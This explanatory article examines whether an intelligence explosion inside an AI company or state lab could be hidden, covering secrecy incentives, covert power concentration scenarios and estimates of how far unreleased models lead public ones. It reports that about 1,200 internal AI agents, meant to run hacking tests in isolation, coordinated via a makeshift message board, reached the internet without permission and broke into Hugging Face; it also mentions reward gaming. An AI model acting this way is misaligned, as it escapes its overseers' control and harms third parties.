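# Could an intelligence explosion be hidden from the public?

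## What would it mean to hide an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems doing AI research make AI capabilities grow much faster than human researchers alone could. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work could design a still better machine, which could then do the same. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The idea now appears in the plans and published data of AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper.

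An intelligence explosion would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic uses the term more strictly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Humans and AI already run a partial version of this loop together. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent in early 2025. Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026 AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development with people supervising it only at a high level, and that by August the figure was 26%. They judge that the productivity gains so far fall short of what an explosion would need, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

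An intelligence explosion would begin inside a company or a government laboratory. Whether it could be hidden from outsiders depends a good deal on what counts as hiding it.

### How AI research could feed on itself

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops in its essay *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, training data and the adjustments developers make to a model after its main training. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the design work of firms such as Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch toolmaker ASML, and the better chips run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and mine the raw materials. Forethought expects the loops to start in that order, each adding to the ones before.

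| Loops running | Main delay in the newest loop | Who would have to take part | Forethought's rough odds that progress keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new top model, less for later adjustments | The owner of the existing chips and algorithms | 50% |
| Software and chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | Also the chip industry in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | 75% |
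| All three | Years to build new factories | Also mining, construction and energy | 90% |

Forethought drew these distinctions partly to work out who would hold power in each case, but they also show how many outsiders would notice. A developer running only the software loop uses chips it already has, so it needs no new factory and no partner in the supply chain. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study for the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that outsiders have so far relied on hardware purchases and resource use as signs of a big advance. A software explosion could leave both almost unchanged.

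The loop that is easiest to hide is also the least certain to work. Researchers describe this uncertainty using the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times output doubles when research effort doubles. If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress fades. If *r* equals 1, the pace holds steady, and if it is above 1, the pace accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. A developer would then not have to keep its secret for very long.

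Computing power may well limit a software explosion, though. The limited data suggest that such an explosion is impossible if experiments need ever more computing power as the largest training runs grow, and nobody has settled whether they do. Forethought also describes a "bumpy" scenario in which software advances quickly by the equivalent of about a thousandfold increase in computing power, then slows. Forethought equates that gain to about one jump the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Further acceleration would then require new chips and factories, which a developer would find much harder to conceal.

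### Five things to hide, and five groups to hide them from

A developer hiding an intelligence explosion could conceal that the project exists, that a particular model exists, how capable the model is, how fast progress is going, or what methods are behind it. The developer can easily keep one of these secret while revealing another.

The leading companies can no longer hide that they are trying to start an intelligence explosion. OpenAI and Anthropic say that AI does a growing share of their research, and they publish figures on it. Only a laboratory unknown to outsiders, most plausibly one run by a state, could still hide the attempt.

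A model's existence is easier to conceal because every model starts in internal deployment, where its developer uses it inside the company before releasing it or without ever releasing it. Outsiders may learn of this only later. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) tried to work out when one model's internal use began from a chart of OpenAI's daily AI spending per researcher, which rose from roughly $150 in early summer to about $600 by late August. His "best guess" was that the rise began when staff got the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

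Outsiders who know that a model exists can tell little about what it can do unless they can test it or see its work. The pace of progress is even harder to see, because tracking it takes a series of measurements that only the developer can make. Stix and colleagues suppose that better algorithms normally cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, and that internal AI raises this yearly factor from 3 to 9. A year of progress at the old rate would then take half a year, because 9^0.5 = 3. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it is the yearly factor that triples, while the rate doubles. An outsider who saw only the released models might mistake a doubling for a good year, or miss it entirely if the developer held back its best models. The forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds that if companies kept to their usual release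 dates while capabilities accelerated, progress would feel smooth to staff but arrive in jumps for everyone else.

Methods are ordinary trade secrets. A company can keep its algorithms secret while disclosing how capable its models are and how quickly they are improving. Rivals would most like to know the methods, but information about capability and the pace of improvement is more useful to a government deciding whether to intervene.

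What it means to hide an intelligence explosion depends as much on who is kept unaware as on what is hidden. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 AI researchers they had invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use, out of public view. On the narrower question of whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected the models to stay internal. By "internal", the interviewees generally meant that the company would not release or sell the model, not necessarily that it would keep the model from the government.

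Governments may know less than that suggests. Chan and colleagues warn that "substantial automation could occur without external visibility", because companies use the relevant systems internally first and reporting rules cover that use poorly. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology complained in January 2026 that policymakers depended too heavily on what companies chose to tell them, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised in May 2026 to publish more detail on how AI tools had sped up its own work. A company that makes such a promise can later decide to stop publishing.

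Foreign intelligence services have sources that the public lacks, so a foreign government might learn of an explosion before the developer's fellow citizens did. Stix and colleagues describe three levels of access to an internal model within a company: all staff, selected teams, or a handful of people such as the leadership. At the narrowest level, most employees would be outsiders too.

### A known company and an unknown project

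Well-known companies can have models that outsiders barely see, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in November 2026. Both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to Mills (2026), who drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The public had seen some of what these models could do. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Unreleased OpenAI models had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues recount that roughly 1,200 internal agents, which were supposed to complete hacking tests in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission.

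The projects were public, and the existence of strong internal models was an open secret. Outsiders could infer from isolated feats that the models were very capable, but they couldn't measure how capable. They had much less evidence about the pace and the methods. Staff knew far more, and some talked to a reporter.

A Chinese chip project followed almost the reverse pattern. Reuters revealed in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool that etches the circuits of the most advanced chips. Only ASML had mastered the technology before. China had never concealed its wish to make its own advanced chips, but it ran this project in secret. Recruits from ASML received identity cards with false names and worked beside former colleagues who also used aliases.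 Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates the wider effort, kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were working on.

The team finished the prototype in early 2025. That April, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop such technology. The remark may still prove right about production, since the prototype had yet to make a working chip when Reuters reported on it, but the prototype's existence suggested that China was years further along than analysts had thought. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor, yet it stayed out of the press for most of a year. Western intelligence services may have known more than the press did. Dutch intelligence had warned in April that China was recruiting Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies.

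The Shenzhen machine shows that a government can announce an ambition and hide the project pursuing it, though the machine is hardware and not an AI model, so it isn't direct evidence of how easily a state could conceal an intelligence explosion. Everyone knew to watch Anthropic and OpenAI and was unsure what they had, whereas in the Shenzhen case ASML's own chief executive misjudged how far a competitor had come.

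### Why secrecy would matter

Stix and colleagues stress most the danger that power could build up unseen. In their scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a company's newest system and begin to use it for their own ends, perhaps drifting slowly from a harmless purpose. The system helps them with political persuasion, intelligence analysis or cyberattacks. A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, any of whom might refuse or talk, but a small group with enough AI labour would need far fewer. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. If an actor gains that advantage in secret, the people responsible for those checks will not know that the checks have stopped working.

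Secrecy would also take away time that society could use to prepare. Stix and colleagues argue that for a decade outsiders could follow AI progress by using the products, and could roughly extrapolate from what they saw. They would lose that ability if developers kept their best systems internal. The lost time would matter more or less depending on how fast AI then drove change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in under a decade. They illustrate the strain by imagining history at ten times its real speed, with the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours. They argue that AI advisers could help with some of the decisions, but that other remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion starts. Early warning would also matter for defence against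 disease. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, as Chan and colleagues note, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

These arguments rest on scenarios. Stix and colleagues, writing in April 2025, acknowledge how little anyone outside the companies knew about internal deployment. Their suggestion that an internal explosion might produce no visible warning looks somewhat too strong after 2026, when the Riemann proof and the Hugging Face break-in both drew attention to unreleased models. Still, neither event came from a system for warning the public. Anthropic could have kept the proof to itself, and OpenAI never meant its agents to leave their test environment.

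Companies also have reasons for secrecy that are not commercial. A hostile state that stole a model capable of driving an explosion could quickly catch up with the leader if it had the computing power to run it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* therefore predicts that companies will tighten security and, as part of that, say less about what their models can do. Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies to withhold such models for fear that others would reverse-engineer or distil them (train another model on their outputs to copy part of their ability). Field and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is that the companies do not trust others to use the technology responsibly. According to Mills, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe that their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, but an Anthropic spokesperson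 told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Hardly anyone in this debate wants full openness. Stix and colleagues themselves recommend limiting which employees can use the most advanced systems, and they want companies to share information on capabilities, test results and safety measures with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. Chan and colleagues want companies to report the pace of progress and the extent of automation to governments and outside auditors. A company could do all of this and still protect its methods and model from theft. But the public would depend on officials to act on what they learned, which is a weak safeguard if the government is the one gaining power. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

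## Why would a developer hide its progress, and why might it not?

In 2026 the leading developers have been announcing that AI is speeding up their research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since around the summer of 2026, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Anyone who predicts that developers will hide their progress is therefore predicting that their incentives will change.

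In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will delay announcing their system while they use it to automate their research. By AGI he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that developers typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed, and he expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* (2025) covers more motives and is less confident, calling a secret explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

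### Fear of spies, rivals, governments and the public

A company might hide its progress because it has good reason to fear theft. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. Some employees had worried about the company's security since before it launched ChatGPT in 2022 (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA to counter foreign spies (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026).

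But weak security also makes secrecy less useful. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports that security assessments placed both companies below the third level of a scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and so short of what they need against skilled state hackers. A company in that position can hide its progress from the public more easily than from the foreign state it is worried about. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to find out about an explosion whether or not the American public does. If he is right, a company that published its models' capabilities would mostly be telling China what it already knew.

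A developer that fears theft has more reason to withhold a model from sale than to hide that it exists, because customers can distil the model by training their own on its outputs. The NSA, CISA and the FBI said in September 2026 that China-based companies were doing this to American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

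A company might also keep quiet so as not to alarm its rivals. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that evidence of an explosion could make competitors redouble their efforts if they believe the winner will take everything. Kokotajlo used to hold a similar view but now thinks that rivals "will be racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless", and the companies' conduct in 2026 supports him. When Anthropic overhauled its safety policy, leaving itself less constrained, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors pressed ahead, according to Fortune (2026). A company that reasons this way has little room to work harder when a competitor announces a speed-up. But that company could still learn from the details, such as which research tasks the competitor had automated and how much time that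 saved. A developer worried about rivals would therefore do better to hide its methods and the size of its lead than to deny that it was accelerating.

According to the forum post, companies may fear that governments will shut a project down, slow it or take it over, especially if the public panics about catastrophe or lost jobs. A government might also nationalise a company to stop anyone using its AI to seize power from the state. Kokotajlo points out that the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

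He nevertheless expects an AGI project to tell the White House, even if its leaders are entirely selfish. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might close it. But if the company had already briefed the president and asked for help keeping the technology from China, the president would be inclined to see the whistleblower as a traitor. On this account, a company that fears being shut down would tell the president but almost no one else.

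The government may have its own reasons to keep a project secret from everyone else. The country that builds superintelligence first would gain a large strategic advantage, as the forum post's author argues, and large military projects are secret by default. But a state gains less from secrecy if foreign intelligence will discover the project anyway. A state that paid for a project would also want to know what it was getting, so at least some officials would be informed, though the author would be surprised if all the important ones were. Some companies might hide their progress from the government itself, because they fear nationalisation or want to keep the military out.

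Companies might later hide their progress to avoid anger over lost jobs. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says the data show that AI has not yet automated any white-collar jobs from end to end, but he thinks it is probably a year or two from automating some. If every release then threatened another group of workers, companies might expect the public or the government to turn against them, while a model used only for AI research inside the company would provoke nobody. As with theft, the danger comes mostly from selling the model, though a frank description of what it could do might cause some of the same alarm.

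Insiders told Mills that the reason for holding models back was safety. A company can do this without wanting secrecy, but safety would also be a convenient excuse. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* mentions that a company could say its model games its training rewards too often to be sold yet. Without access to the model, outsiders would struggle to tell an honest delay from a pretext. Patel rejects the safety reasoning even when it is sincere, because a model too untrustworthy for the public is even more dangerous when it is building its own successor.

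### Why release might stop paying

Patel's main argument, which doesn't depend on fear, is that as self-improvement speeds up, the leading company will have more to lose and less to gain from releasing its best model.

A developer might hide its progress because releasing a model takes people and chips away from improving the next one. Before a release, a company has to build filters against misuse, design the product, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model for general uses that don't help with AI research, such as making slide presentations and animated videos. A few weeks of this work matter little when progress is slow, but in the middle of an intelligence explosion the company could lose a good part of its lead.

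The same release delay also hides more progress when progress is faster. If the pace rose fourfold, a company that released a model three months after building it would hold back what used to be a year's progress. The gap between internal and public models would therefore widen even if companies released their models as promptly as before, and Patel suspects that they will take longer.

As for the benefits, Patel argues that a company would earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling somewhat more of its current models. His evidence comes from a leaked letter to investors in Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026), by the forum user AdamYedidia, quotes a passage in which Patel cites two figures from the letter. Anthropic's own use accounts for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less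 than 10% in the first half of 2026, and more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments or its own use of Claude. Patel concludes that the companies are in the business of recursive self-improvement and merely "happen to be serving users on the way".

These estimates may be biased, because they come from an investor whose fund is betting on Anthropic and expects "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing does support Patel's general picture. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Even so, a company that uses most of its computing power for research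 may depend heavily on customers, since their payments help fund the research. Patel's argument also requires that the company can do without those customers.

### What openness still brings in

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives three reasons why companies were not already building in secret in 2025. Some founders, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, seemed to enjoy building in public. A well-known product made it easier to hire people. And investors wanted to see revenue and user growth.

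As long as companies need human researchers, hiring is a stronger check on secrecy than founders' intentions, which can change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. If candidates cared as much about openness, a company that became secretive would lose some of them to rivals. Losing them would matter less once AI did most of the research.

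Companies also learn from their users. If training a powerful model requires interactions with customers, its developer will have to release something close to its best model. Kokotajlo accepts that training on millions of customer conversations would be hard to conceal, but expects AGI to be possible without it. A company needs outside users to find out how well its model handles a hospital's records or a law firm's contracts, but it employs many of the best judges of AI research itself. If the figures in the leaked letter are about right, these employees already use its models enough to give it a lot to learn from.

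Competition is the most immediate of these pressures. Customers can switch between models easily, so a company whose products are no better than its rivals' takes a considerable risk if it keeps a better model to itself. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter, but Mowshowitz considers this weak by the company's standards and attributes it partly to a period when its models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others. Kahn (2026) notes in *The big takeaways and big questions from Anthropic's S-1* that OpenAI was also winning customers by charging less than Anthropic.

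Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models suggests how strong the commercial incentive to release a model can be. The company first gave Claude Mythos only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, but before long it put a model of the same class on general sale with safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus complains that Anthropic "tacked some guardrails on, and pushed it out the door". He sees the episode as a publicity routine that goes back to 2019, when OpenAI described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. A more charitable reading is that Anthropic needed time to prepare the safeguards.

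### Could weaker models pay for a secret explosion?

A company that withheld its best model would still have to pay for its chips. The forum post estimates that an intelligence explosion could plausibly cost anywhere from $70 million to $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. The estimate is very rough. The top of the range is nearly 30,000 times the bottom, and the post derives it by holding training costs fixed and "naively extrapolating". The main case is meant to lie near the range's logarithmic midpoint, which is about $12 billion.

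Private investors have funded projects of this size before. The post lists the Channel Tunnel ($21 billion in today's money), the Gorgon gas project in Australia ($54 billion), and the $40 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2025. But the backers of the tunnel and the gas project knew what they were buying, while investors in a secret intelligence explosion would have to trust the developer about much of what they were funding.

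By late 2026 the leading companies may not need to ask investors for more money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, which is more than the post's main case estimates an intelligence explosion would cost, even at the high end. Its operations had also generated $3.9 billion in free cash flow in the first half of the year. If that estimate is about right, Anthropic could pay for an explosion without selling anything new, though its cash would cover less than a tenth of the $2 trillion at the top of the post's full range.

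But Anthropic has other bills. Kahn adds up its planned spending on data centres and chips and gets as much as $808 billion, about six times its cash. The contracts run over different periods and Anthropic can cancel some of them, but covering the total would take twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can afford to neglect its customers for some months. To do so for several years, it would need money from a government or very patient investors.

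A developer hiding its progress could still keep selling customers weaker models, which cost less to run and need less protection from thieves. According to the forum post, a company in an explosion should also be able to make small, cheap models that are as good as the best its competitors sell, and use most of its chips for research. It could offer a few clients limited access to a stronger model in fields such as quantitative finance, where clever work pays extremely well, or go into those businesses itself. Mills describes a similar idea under discussion in 2026, in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and outsiders benefit through products for science, mathematics or office work.

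Such a plan could probably pay for an explosion lasting months if the company's second-best model was as good as anyone else's best. One commenter under the post observed that slightly worse models are often cheap and good enough. Weaker models therefore have customers, but many competitors sell them, which keeps prices down. A company without a lead would be selling an inferior product when it needed the money.

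Public shareholders could do little to force Anthropic to release a model. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. An independent trust can generally choose a majority of the board. Public shareholders who dislike a decision to hold a model back can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders.

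### If progress is gradual, is there anything to hide?

The same commenter doubted the whole scenario. A secret explosion seemed to require a sudden jump in capability, but the commenter expected ordinary acceleration. It also seemed to require that the extra intelligence be very valuable, which is less likely if several companies are closely matched and cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones. The commenter thought the evidence up to 2025 mostly made a secret explosion look less likely. If all this is right, a company has little to hide at any given moment and loses sales by hiding it.

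The post's author replied that progress can be smooth for a company's staff and still reach everyone else in jumps. Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and its research gradually speeds up to ten times its old pace. Its staff then see a slightly better system every week, while its customers get two and a half years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in one release.

The commenter was only partly persuaded. If capabilities accelerated slowly and predictably, the releases might not feel like jumps. A model can also become more intelligent without becoming much more useful.

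The author's answer shows that gradual progress can surprise outsiders. It is weaker evidence that a company can keep that progress secret, because in this example the public learns of it at the next release. To hide the explosion for longer, the company would have to skip releases or deliberately sell a weaker product, which would expose it to the competition the commenter described. Three months of secrecy could be enough if the explosion were very fast. If it took two years, the company would have to hold back repeatedly while its rivals decided whether to do the same.

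### What a clear lead would change

A developer with close rivals loses sales by holding back its progress. If two companies are level and one holds back three months of progress, it will sell the worse product until the other does the same. If both hold back, either can win customers by releasing first.

A company with a clear lead has less reason to be open. If its internal model is a year ahead of anything its competitors sell, it can release a model slightly better than theirs and keep most of its lead secret. Its customers have no better alternative, so it loses little revenue. It also has more to lose from theft and more to gain from using its chips for research. If AI has also replaced many of its researchers and it has enough cash to wait, most of the pressures to be open weaken at the same time. A government contract could have a similar effect by removing the need for other customers.

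However, the leader would have to know it was ahead to hold back its best models with confidence. Companies know more about their rivals' released models than their unreleased ones, and a rival may be holding back too. A company that believes it leads by a year might lead by a month, or not at all, and would find out only when the rival released something better. This uncertainty gives even a leader some reason to keep selling models close to its best, though that reason weakens with each disappointing release from a rival.

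A clear lead would also draw attention. The commenter argued that if only one or two companies could start an intelligence explosion, many governments would know which ones to watch and could police them more easily than a crowded field. A leader also might not follow its incentives. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He is hardly an impartial source, but with 50.1% of the votes the founders could make such a choice again, whether it meant publishing their progress or hiding it.

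## How far ahead of public models are the unreleased ones?

In 2026 the leading companies' unreleased models have probably been two to five months ahead of the public ones. That range rests on one informed guess and one calculation from a chart of Anthropic's models, so it could easily be wrong. A gap of that size hides little when AI improves at its ordinary pace, but if AI research ran ten times as fast, the same few months would hide progress that would ordinarily take years.

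### How long companies have held models back

A model's release lag is the time between its first use inside the company and its public release. Companies seldom publish the date of first use, so outsiders usually work it out later from scattered disclosures. The lags in the best-known cases aren't all measured from the same point.

The longest completed lags are from an earlier period. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders write that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. They count ten months for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, because a forerunner known as "Q*" existed by November 2023 and the first versions of o1 came out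 in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. A year later OpenAI had a model that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reported that the company would not release it for months.

| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (history) | End of pretraining, August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
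| o1 (history) | "Q*" exists, by November 2023 | First public versions, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model (history) | Gold-medal result, July 2025 | Still unreleased in late August 2025 | Months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, results only | Internal use, from late February 2026 | Test results published, April 2026 | About 1 month |
| Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos | Internal use of Mythos Preview, from late February 2026 | Public release, June 2026 | About 3½ months |
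| An unnamed Anthropic model | Disclosed in August 2026 | No release planned | No end |

The two oldest figures overstate how long OpenAI held back a finished product. After pretraining GPT-4, OpenAI still had to turn the model into a usable assistant and test it. Q* was early work on the method behind o1, so the ten months mostly measure how long it took to turn a research result into a product. The lag would be thirteen months if measured to the release of the full version of o1, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates to December 2024.

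Buck and Anders think competition has shortened lags since then. OpenAI's lead has shrunk, and they doubt it could still keep a leading model to itself for seven months. In 2026, however, safety concerns and government action tended to lengthen lags.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic's staff had an early version in late February. By about the start of April, outsiders knew that the model existed and that Anthropic was keeping it internal, as Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #162* (2026) noted. Anthropic then published its test results, about a month after internal use began by Buck and Anders's count. Most people couldn't use a similar model until Anthropic launched Fable on 9 June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The public learned roughly how good Mythos was long before it could try a model of that class. For secrecy, the delay before the results were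 published matters more than the delay before release, provided that the results are honest and reasonably complete.

The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable three days after its launch, and the model returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government also restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) warns that such measures, however well meant, widen the gap between internal and public models, because the company can keep using the model while everyone else waits.

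Some models are never released. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), described two internal models. One was broadly similar to Mythos. The other was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", and Anthropic meant to use it only inside the company. A model like that has no release lag, so the relevant measure is how long public models take to catch up with it. Anthropic disclosed the model and roughly how capable it was, so it withheld access without hiding the capability.

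### Two attempts to size the gap

Release dates show how long people waited for particular models, but not how much better the internal models were in the meantime. Buck and Anders approach this question with a thought experiment. Buck, who drafted their essay, asks how many months into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be worth as much to him as the private information he would get from working at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. His answer is two and a half months. He also asked company staff informally, and their median answer was similar.

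The guess is about useful knowledge in general, not just model capabilities. Buck and Anders think the most valuable inside information is how companies train their models to behave well, what problems come up, and how far one can trust the people in charge. They think insiders have only a small advantage in knowledge of capabilities, since companies now tend to release models soon after training and testing them. Insiders also get surprised. OpenAI's staff did not foresee the public reaction to ChatGPT, and many employees of American companies did not expect the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to be as good as it was.

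The guess is a poor measure of what the public is missing. Buck knows many people at AI companies and hears their gossip, so an ordinary reader of the news is further behind than he is. Employees don't know everything either, because companies keep some work within particular teams. Buck and Anders think a technical employee knows more than half of what a chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't, which still leaves a good deal that only the leadership knows. Employees of one company also have to wait for most of the news from the others.

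*If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (Brinton, 2026) measures capability directly, though only at Anthropic. The data come from a chart in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). METR is an evaluation organisation that Anthropic allowed to examine unpublished information. The chart places Anthropic's public and internal models on the company's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Brinton compared the two groups day by day from late February to late September 2026 and found that the internal models were ahead by about 5 points on average, or 5.4 counting the weeks when Fable was off the market.

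The best released models have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's public index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Before that, models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, 5 points is 4.3 months of progress and 5.4 points is 4.6 months.

But Anthropic may have been moving faster than that. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 times when other companies' models were included. If the earlier pace was 14 points a year, doubling it would mean Anthropic gained 5 points in 2.1 months. At 1.4 times the earlier pace, the same gain would take 3.1 months, which is closer to the three and a half months between the first internal use of Mythos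 and the launch of Fable.

The 4.3 months and the 2.1 months describe the same gap. The public was missing 4.3 months of progress, measured at the old pace, and would need 2.1 months to catch up if it followed Anthropic's internal models at the new pace. When progress accelerates, the two figures diverge, and the second can stay reassuringly small while the first keeps growing.

All these conversions are rough. Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch's but relies mostly on its own benchmarks, and the two scales have too little in common for their scores to be directly comparable, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. A point on Anthropic's index could therefore be worth more or less than a point on Epoch's. A more basic problem, which Lewis (2026) raises in *General capability*, is that nobody has found a scale of AI capability on which a point always means the same amount of improvement,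 as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Five points near the top of the index might be a much bigger step than five points lower down, or a smaller one.

Brinton's average probably overstates the gap in some ways and understates it in others. The period it covers starts just as Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic, and Mythos was an unusually large jump, so starting a few months earlier might well have given a smaller gap. The average also compares Anthropic's internal models only with its own public models, so it overstates the public's lag whenever another company was selling a better one. But METR's chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so the true gap was wider if a small team had a model earlier. Outsiders also can't check what else the company had, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most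 informative.

The gap also changes between releases, which an average doesn't show. Suppose a company releases a new model every three months, and each one is two months old when it comes out. The public's best model is then two months old right after a release and five months old just before the next. Measuring the gap on release day would therefore understate how large it usually is.

Buck's guess and Brinton's calculation are close, but they don't strongly confirm each other, because Buck estimated the value of many kinds of information and Brinton measured test scores. Still, they make it hard to believe that the leading companies' unreleased models were a year or more ahead of their products in mid-2026, unless Anthropic concealed a much better model from METR and from most of its own staff.

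### What unreleased models leave behind

A company can keep a model off the market, but outsiders may see the results if the company uses it for anything ambitious. The most striking example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a timeline from a letter published by Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked on the proof with Claude. The timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, and ends on 16 November, when Alpöge and Claude had proved a more general form of the hypothesis. Alpöge announced the proof four days later.

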